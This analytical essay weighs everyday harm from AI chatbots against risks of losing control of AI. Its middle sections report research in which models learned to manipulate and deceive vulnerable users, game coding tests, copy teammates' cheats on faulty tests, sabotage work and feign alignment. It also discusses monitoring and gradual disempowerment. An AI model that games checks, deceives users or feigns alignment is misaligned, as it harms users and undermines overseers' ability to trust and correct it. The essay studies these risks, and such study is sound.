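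Ten minutes a day is probably a realistic amount of use for many people. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to October 2026 OpenAI figures cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. But people who talk to AI for company use it much more. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analyses a survey of 467 such users, who averaged about 5.5 hours a week. That is nearly five times the minimum in the Replika trial, so the trial provides little evidence about heavy users.

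The trial also provides little evidence about rare harm. If one in a thousand users came to serious harm, a trial with 90 chatbot users would have less than a one in ten chance of including any of them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks the researchers varied how participants communicated with a chatbot and what they talked about, then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, counts a four-week trial of this kind among the strongest evidence that AI companions might displace human company, but notes that it had no group without AI. Such a trial can show that one kind of chatbot is worse than another, but not whether people would have been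 better off with none. Differences between light and heavy users may also reflect self-selection, because participants largely chose how much to talk.

The only evidence on effects over a year is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. After allowing for earlier well-being and later use, the researchers found no direct link between how much people used the app at the start and their well-being a year later.

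They did find an indirect link. People who used the app heavily at first tended to keep doing so, and people who used it heavily at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. Through this route, using the app one standard deviation more at the start went with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, a very small effect. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which Zhang and colleagues think may explain why they felt worse. But the study measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the same pattern would appear if people had lost touch with friends for another reason and then turned to the app.

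Dropout makes even this small effect uncertain. Almost 63 per cent of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had used the chatbot less intensively at the start than those who did not, and had also been less happy. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they could not know what happened to the others during the year, such as whether they got bored with the app or became severely dependent on it.

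### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations concern individual deaths, which surveys and trials of this size are unlikely to detect. In August 2025 a Californian family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.

By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harm, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued the company in June, and the attorneys general of eight states sued on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants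 to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

These are unproven allegations. In early December, the states' cases were about two to six months old. Even a verdict might not settle whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state could win by showing that OpenAI misled customers about safety, without proving what led any one person to suicide. A family could lose on a legal point even if the chatbot had contributed to the death.

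Even when the conversations survive, it is hard to establish whether an assistant caused harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she would otherwise have told one of them, the chatbot may have deprived her of a chance to get help. But she might have told nobody, in which case it may have made little difference, and we can't tell which from her messages.

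A company's safeguards are easier to test. OpenAI introduced a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026 and promised to alert parents to dangerous conversations. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI said the alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, 凤凰网 reports. The chatbot did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised.

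A parent who links an account on the day they become worried would probably expect the link to work that evening, so the delay is a real fault whichever version is correct. But it is a fault in a safeguard, and the test did not show how many teenagers have been harmed because of it.

### The benefits

Assistants also help people, and a fair assessment has to weigh these benefits against the harm. In experiments that De Freitas reviews and helped to run, talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In one of these experiments, people felt the benefit each day for a week, but it did not grow over time. In another study, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week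 study, students given a wellness-focused companion had better well-being than students not given one.

The survey analysed by Sahandi and Banks points to a similar limit. People with closer bonds to their AI felt much more cared for in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to how lonely they were in general. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the AI changed either feeling.

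The most striking evidence of benefit is that 3 per cent of Replika users in one study said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The same share of all 2.5 million Replika users would be 75,000 people. But people who volunteer for such a study may be those most grateful to the app, and nobody can know what they would have done without it. The claim that an app saved a life is as hard to check as the claim that it caused a death, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other.

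Most use of assistants has little to do with loneliness or crisis. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't measure how much they benefit, but even a small benefit to each of the more than a billion people who use assistants could add up to a large one. Whether the total benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on values, because people will disagree about how to weigh hours saved on homework against lives lost.

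### How many people come to serious harm each year?

Nobody has measured how common or how serious the harm from assistants is, but a rough calculation can at least show what we would need to know. Serious harm here means a death, an injury, a hospital stay or the lasting loss of a relationship, a job or savings that would not have happened without the assistant. The calculation starts from the share of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user's beliefs or actions had been distorted. This share is 0.066 per cent if no conversation showed signs of both.

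| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with assistants per day | 100 million | 500 million | The low figure is the one Sharma and colleagues used; the high one assumes 1.2 billion people having about three a week |
| Share with signs of distortion | 0.066% | 0.066% | Measured, but only for Claude |
| Such conversations per affected person per year | 100 | 10 | Guess |
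| Share of affected people who come to serious harm because of the assistant | 1% | 10% | Guess |
| **People seriously harmed per year** | **about 2,400** | **about 1.2 million** | |

On the high estimate, about one user in 1,000 would come to serious harm each year, and on the low estimate, about one in 500,000. The two guesses account for a factor of 100 in that 500-fold difference. The Replika trial and the Character.AI survey were both too small to distinguish between these rates. The companies could replace the first guess with a measurement fairly easily, by counting how many accounts the flagged conversations come from. The second is harder to measure, because someone would have to follow the affected people for months and compare them with similar people who did not use an assistant.

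The true number could also lie outside the range. Companion apps may have a higher rate of distortion than Claude, and the calculation leaves out dependence that builds up slowly without any single bad conversation. But many of the distortions that the AI graders flagged may have been trivial or false positives. The range also doesn't subtract people whom an assistant saved from serious harm.

Suicide shows how much this last omission matters. If about 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year anyway, a 1 per cent change would mean 1,000 more or 1,000 fewer deaths a year. None of the studies so far could detect a change of that size, or even show whether it was an increase or a decrease.

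## Do the two risks share causes, and can one grow into the other?

Everyday harm and loss of control could be connected in two ways, either of which could be true without the other. They could have a common cause, if the training that teaches an assistant to flatter people also teaches an agent to cheat. Or everyday harm could accumulate, as millions of people let AI systems make more of their decisions, until humanity has lost control without any system escaping.

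### Rewarding a substitute for what people want

Developers can't directly reward good advice or good code, so they reward something they can measure, such as a person's rating or whether a program passes its tests. A model can earn a high rating by agreeing with a user who is wrong, and it can pass the tests by tampering with them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits features that were associated with high rewards during training.

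Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A check of such a model's behaviour with 50 random users would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. This is probably the clearest link between the two risks, because the same training produced both harm to users and conduct that ordinary checks could miss. But the users were simulated and open to manipulation by design, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, without showing that it occurs in any product.

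Preference training may also deserve less of the blame than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues against blaming preferences for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' result also leaves room for other causes, since the training they analysed amplifies a tendency the model already has. Developers sometimes train a model on pairs of answers written by other models, one preferred and one rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the new model can pick up sycophancy from those models even if the data look neutral. A model might therefore still flatter users even if its developer stopped collecting thumbs-up ratings.

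### Does one bad habit lead to worse ones?

A common cause would be more worrying if learning one bad habit led a model to develop others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

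The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. When the researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example for educational purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The model that did become misaligned may have learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms people, rather than just to write bad code.

Developers don't normally train assistants on concealed sabotage, though, and Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers were more common when a question resembled the training examples. They also distinguish the effect from sycophancy and reward hacking, because the harmful answers served no particular goal.

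Reward hacking occurs in ordinary training, so experiments on it are more relevant to real products. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained them on tasks from the company's real training where those cheats worked. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' aims. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented these other behaviours, which again suggests that the apparent intent matters.

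Researchers who tried to reproduce this with openly available models have had mixed results. In one attempt, most of the models learned to cheat, but only some went on to wider misconduct, mainly a willingness to frame a colleague. In another, two models found many cheats without hints and used some of them on unfamiliar tasks, but did no worse than before on the misconduct tests Anthropic had used. The hints may explain the difference, because text that describes cheating may also teach a model to associate cheating with bad characters. But the models and training tasks also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

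Learning to flatter seems to do less damage. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, trained openly available models to be more sycophantic, then tested them for truthfulness, willingness to help with harmful requests, lying, and attitudes to things like power. Their misalignment scores rose by less than 5 percentage points. This comes closest to testing whether an assistant like Ellen's could become more dangerous, and it suggests that learning to flatter does not by itself make a model much more dangerous. However, the tests consisted mostly of questions, so they are weak evidence of how a sycophantic agent would behave on a long task.

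As a side effect, the training did make most of the models better at telling whether an AI researcher or an ordinary user had written a request. A model trained to please might then do whatever it predicts a researcher would find interesting, including misbehaving. Baek and colleagues suggest that some apparent scheming in safety tests is this kind of performance, though they do not rule out real scheming. Sycophancy could therefore make the risk of loss of control harder to measure, even if it does not increase that risk.

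Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Seventy per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started without an example.

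The agents did not always keep cheating. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate fell from 70 to 39 per cent. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid's results help to explain how reward hacking could spread through a group of agents, as it did at OpenAI in 2026, but cheating on the second programming problem was the same kind of misconduct as cheating on the first.

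### Where the comparison breaks down

An assistant can flatter someone one reply at a time, without a plan. Baek and colleagues separate sycophancy from scheming because scheming requires a goal that persists across situations and a deliberate effort to hide it, while sycophancy requires neither. Ellen could end her assistant's influence by deleting it, and nothing about its flattery would lead it to resist. Conversely, an agent that breaks into a server may never flatter anyone.

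Companies also have different incentives to fix cheating and flattery. Customers may complain when a coding agent fakes a test result, because they end up with broken software. But they may give a good rating to an assistant that wrongly agrees with them, as users of Claude often did after potentially disempowering conversations. Competition could therefore reduce cheating sooner than flattery, even if both began with the same flaw in training.

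The claim that the two risks share causes holds up fairly well when it is about training methods. There is some evidence that cheating can lead to worse conduct in certain conditions, but very little evidence that flattery does.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

Everyday harm might still grow into a catastrophe even if no model becomes more malicious. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one begins with smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

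Her illustration is set in 2040, when personalised assistants serve as companions and help make decisions throughout society. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

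In Kasirzadeh's scenario, assistants contribute mainly by making people easier to manipulate and less able to agree on facts. Most of the destruction comes from the cyberattack, the economic crash and the wars. A sceptic could accept all the research on sycophancy and still doubt that those events would follow. Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability.

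She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example, the COVID-19 pandemic, shows how quickly trouble can spread from one region to the rest of the world. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, so the example doesn't support her implication that a collapse today could end humanity.

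*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim in its title. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is a common example. It is much easier to believe that misleading assistants are a risk factor than that they would lead to collapse. However, a risk factor can be tiny, so showing that misleading assistants are one would not establish how much they matter.

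### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs neither a rogue AI nor a sudden collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour equal about 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

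If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, institutions can keep running without keeping people content. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a company may replace its staff only to avoid losing customers to a competitor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the harshest version, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. In a milder version, people live comfortably but have little say over what happens.

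Personalised assistants could contribute to loss of control by weakening the link between what people want and what they tell institutions. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a local forest but is short of time, and asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. One comment that misstates its sender's view changes little, but if assistants wrote most comments, officials could respond to opinions that residents do not hold. Human values could also lose influence at work. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

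This path from a single user to a whole society has several steps, and the evidence for them varies greatly. Some people clearly hand over personal judgements. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users had Claude script their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. But severe cases were rare, and delegating a task does not always mean losing control of it, since a driver who relies on satellite navigation still decides where to go.

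It is less clear that distorted individual judgements would add up across a population. A flattering assistant pushes each user towards what that user already thinks, so the errors of a million users may partly cancel out in an election. They would not cancel out if a widely used assistant favoured the same policy with everybody. But the hidden eight-week campaign on basic income had almost no effect. The studies of delegation cover individuals, not the institutions they deal with.

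The next link is that AI replaces people across most of the economy and government. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires this replacement to be nearly complete, because institutions that still depend on millions of workers have to take account of them. Capable agents make that easier to imagine than it was in January 2025, when they wrote. But this link has little to do with assistants harming anyone. A completely honest and reliable AI would probably replace workers faster than one that flatters and cheats, since employers would trust it with more. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more likely to result from AI's everyday usefulness than from everyday harm.

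The last link is that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, which can be less accountable because they rely less on their citizens' taxes. But Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Pensioners also have considerable influence in many democracies, though most no longer work. These cases suggest that established rights can outlast the economic need that helped create them, at least while other people still staff the government and the army.

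### Would people notice and stop it?

One objection to predictions of a slow catastrophe is that people would have time to correct it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements and changes in public attitudes. Technology has also often developed in unexpected ways, so extending present trends in a straight line is unlikely to predict the future well.

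The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why some corrections could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support people who have lost their jobs. This prevents poverty, but those people now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits influencing politicians and public opinion.

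Societies have corrected some harm from assistants. OpenAI began withdrawing its most flattering update within three days, and several states have sued the company. But users could see the flattery, and the lawsuits concern harm to particular people. A gradual loss of influence might come with rising incomes and better public services, which would give people less reason to object. Resistance also might not be peaceful, and Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could cause major disruption before the most advanced systems arrive.

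A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose damage to a society's institutions runs from 0 to 100, and AI adds a fixed number of points each year. People repair some of the damage, but badly damaged institutions are worse at repairing anything:

points repaired per year = 0.1 × damage × (1 − damage/100)

Repair peaks at 2.5 points a year, when damage stands at 50. Starting from zero, damage levels off at about 28 if AI adds 2 points a year, but never levels off if AI adds 3. A fairly small difference in the rate of harm can therefore determine whether a society copes or collapses. The real rates are unknown, so it is too early to be confident of either outcome.

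### Which remedies would help with both?

Some remedies could reduce both risks even if neither risk leads to the other. The entries below are judgements about each remedy's plausible effects, not measurements.

| Remedy | Everyday harm to users | Loss of control of agents | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training that does not reward mere approval | Reduces flattery | Helps if developers also fix tests that agents can cheat | Little effect |
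| Outside testing | Helps if it includes long conversations | Helps if models behave the same way outside tests | Little effect |
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that one family or clinic would miss | Warns other developers | Little effect, as there may be no incident to report |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to prevent harm that victims can prove | Works for limited damage, but no company could pay for a catastrophe | Little effect |
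| Age limits and design rules for companions | Protects some vulnerable users | No effect | May slow growing dependence |
| Secure testing environments | No effect | Contains agents during tests, but not after release | No effect |
| Monitoring conversations | Can detect a crisis, at a cost to privacy | Can detect misuse or a rogue agent | Could make it worse by giving companies or governments more power over people |
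| Tracking how many decisions AI makes | Little effect | Little effect | Could give early warning |

The most natural remedy for a common cause seems to be changing what training rewards. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) split the reward into five parts, including factual correctness, resistance to pressure and not agreeing for the sake of it. Sycophancy fell on every measure in all five trained models, and by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure absent from the training. Developers could apply the same principle to coding agents by rewarding them for reporting a faulty test instead of only for passing it. But that would require a different reward and different checks, so success in reducing sycophancy would not automatically carry over to cheating.

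Outside testers would need to study models over long periods and in teams, as well as single answers from single models. Ellen's trouble built up over six weeks, and the agents in Vaid's experiments behaved much worse in teams than alone. Catching misconduct may not be enough to stop it. In one of those experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw a cheat copied it, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. Warnings from an honest agent worked better. In another experiment, where the record contained a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

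Incident reporting has already been useful for agents, since Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A similar system for assistants could collect reports from doctors, schools and families. It would work best for sudden harm, because someone who slowly comes to depend on an assistant may never have a specific incident to report.

The sharpest conflict is between monitoring and privacy. A company has to examine a user's conversations to notice that the user is in danger, and it has to know who the user is to alert a parent. Age limits raise a similar problem, because checking ages can mean collecting more personal data. A company that only wants to count problems can avoid part of the conflict by having AI models read the conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, but a count does not help the person in trouble. Monitoring agents raises far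 fewer privacy concerns in a company's own test environment than in somebody's mailbox, where a record of the agent's actions also contains details of that person's life.

Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for sudden and slow AI catastrophes. To prevent sudden ones, she proposes central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For slow ones, she proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They suggest first measuring, for example, AI's share of economic output and the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. Such figures would show how much people rely on AI, but a company could let AI make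 most of its decisions and still serve its customers well. Regulators would therefore also have to check whether people could overrule those decisions.

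## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from everyday harm?

Some remedies could reduce both risks, but campaigning for them and writing them into law takes attention and money. The distraction argument holds that talk of catastrophe uses these up. In June 2023 editors at the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the risks AI poses today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

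### The argument and its premises

The distraction argument is strongest when it doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. An executive may sincerely fear extinction, and a journalist may believe it is the bigger story. But if extinction dominates hearings and front pages, there is less room for a family whose son confided in a chatbot.

Swoboda and colleagues used newspaper articles and blog posts to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from everyday harm. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. In their version, such talk attracts hype and investment to AI and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation. It also helps companies steer public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to write laws about AI systems that don't exist yet. If all this happens, people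 do less about the harm AI is already causing.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than frightening talk about AI does, because its success attracted money and also made people worry. That is plausible, but frightening talk could still have contributed to the rise.

Swoboda and colleagues' reply about executives is their weakest. They point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy. But signing an open letter is not the same as meeting a head of government. AI executives met President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The tobacco comparison also can't explain why AI executives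 talk up the dangers of their product, since tobacco companies usually played theirs down, as Swoboda and colleagues themselves say.

They also found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the chief executive called them "unacceptable" and Google withdrew the feature. That year OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, which a company trying to promote discussion of AI's dangers would be unlikely to do. Both examples are now old, though. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for a slowdown, so at least some companies now talk about future risks a great deal, whatever their reasons.

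Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These are good counterexamples to the claim that politicians think only about the future, but there are only two of them.

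Even if talk of catastrophe had all four effects, attention to one AI risk might increase attention to others rather than reduce it. Swoboda and colleagues note that search interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as existential risk became a popular subject, and that organisations working on ethics kept getting grants. But this evidence comes from 2023, when interest in almost everything to do with AI was rising, and interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if existential risk had not also been drawing attention. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a developer worried about present harm might remove biased and abusive text from the training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that a waste of time.

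### What headlines do to readers

The best direct test is a set of three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 from Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions on a single theme, either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets differed more in content than in tone.

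Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Not every experiment included every measure. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people, US) | May (3,000 people, US and UK) | June (4,800 people, US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
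| AI's capability to cause existential harm, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same, scale of 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same, scale of 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

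The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in February they made people more worried about immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in June. Based on the June figures, the true effect on that measure was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in May. But half of the May sample was British and the June sample had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

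In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm threatens human survival. Perhaps they found it hard to imagine an outcome they considered unlikely. If so, the ratings are a less reliable measure of how severe they think existential harm would be.

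These results are solid but narrow. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics fear the effect of years of coverage. The immediate harms were mainly bias, misinformation, lost jobs and the like, so the experiments did not test concern about assistants or companion chatbots. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

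### From readers to newsrooms and budgets

A reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about harm from chatbots, but front pages, foundation grants and committee hearing days are limited, so giving more of them to one risk leaves less for the other. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They treat the experiments as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract individual readers from everyday harm, but leave open whether it affects the political agenda, funding and regulation.

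Distraction is hard to define for an institution. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about AI last year, 60 of them about everyday harm, and this year it runs 300, of which 90 are about everyday harm. The share has halved, from 60 to 30 per cent, but the number has risen by half. A critic of talk about catastrophe could cite the fall in share, and a defender could cite the rise in number. The share matters more when something is fixed, such as the number of days a legislature sits, while the total matters more to someone looking for proof that chatbots have hurt people.

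Warnings of extinction can attract a lot of attention. Evan Hubinger's post agreeing with Coxon had 37 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. But we don't know what its readers would otherwise have read, and many might not have read about AI at all.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic complained that people were so fixated on hypothetical superintelligence that they were forgetting the damage AI already does. He cited a CNN story about an American military analyst who had used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's output falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to help intercept the ship before officials checked the report and called off the operation.

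Marcetic argues that a flawed system can be extremely dangerous without being clever, though he does not want people to ignore rogue agents. The example supports him well. It also shows how poorly the usual categories work, because an ordinary chatbot error might have started a war between nuclear powers. But it is weak evidence that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from everyday harm, since CNN published the story on 18 September, at the height of the argument about extinction.

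### Do warnings of doom make AI companies richer?

Marcus makes the more serious accusation that a decade of doom talk has, on balance, made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, and he thinks this concentration of power is itself dangerous. Whenever people cry that AI will kill everyone, he writes, "VCs [venture capitalists] toss in billions more." He adds that the safety work these campaigners have paid for has not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

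Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity also imply that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, does not doubt that the fear is sincere, but thinks an honest warning can still work as advertising: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

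The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives Marcus's claim some support. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and of Anthropic in 2021 said they wanted to make advanced AI safe, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. People who feared the technology therefore helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. This is probably the best evidence for his claim, though it concerns the companies' early years.

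It is much less clear that warnings attract the billions invested in AI today. Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI, although Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, was openly sceptical of speculation about extinction. Investors will evidently fund data centres without such warnings. AI shares fell after Coxon's resignation, but the alarm did not deter investors for long. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). However, Anthropic also had a product that many businesses wanted, which explains the demand for its shares at least as well as the warnings do.

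Serazio's own research also fits his argument rather badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people build a business. In their advertising, companies mostly present AI as useful and friendly. Fear might still influence investors or governments, but neither Serazio nor Marcus gives figures to show that it does.

### AlgorithmWatch's more moderate criticism

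AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the sole focus. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They agree that future people matter, but object to reasoning in which even a 1 per cent chance of affecting endless future generations outweighs any harm to people alive today. Because people who reason this way cannot treat a present violation of rights as comparably important, Loi and colleagues think the two sides cannot really share an agenda.

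This is a better argument than the claim that everyone is being misled, because it shows how one concern could crowd out another. But it applies only to people whose worry about catastrophe depends on counting future generations. Someone who shares Hubinger's view that AI could kill everyone within ten years can worry just about people alive today.

Loi and colleagues also point out that the causes of a catastrophe may be political. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weak democracy might be unable to cooperate against a dangerous AI. They suspect that forecasters neglect such causes because they are hard to model, though they admit this would need more research.

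Their evidence of political influence is specific but limited. In 2022 a fellowship from Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators to lead the Senate's AI forums. That shows access, but only one of the nine forums dealt mainly with long-term and catastrophic risk, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright.

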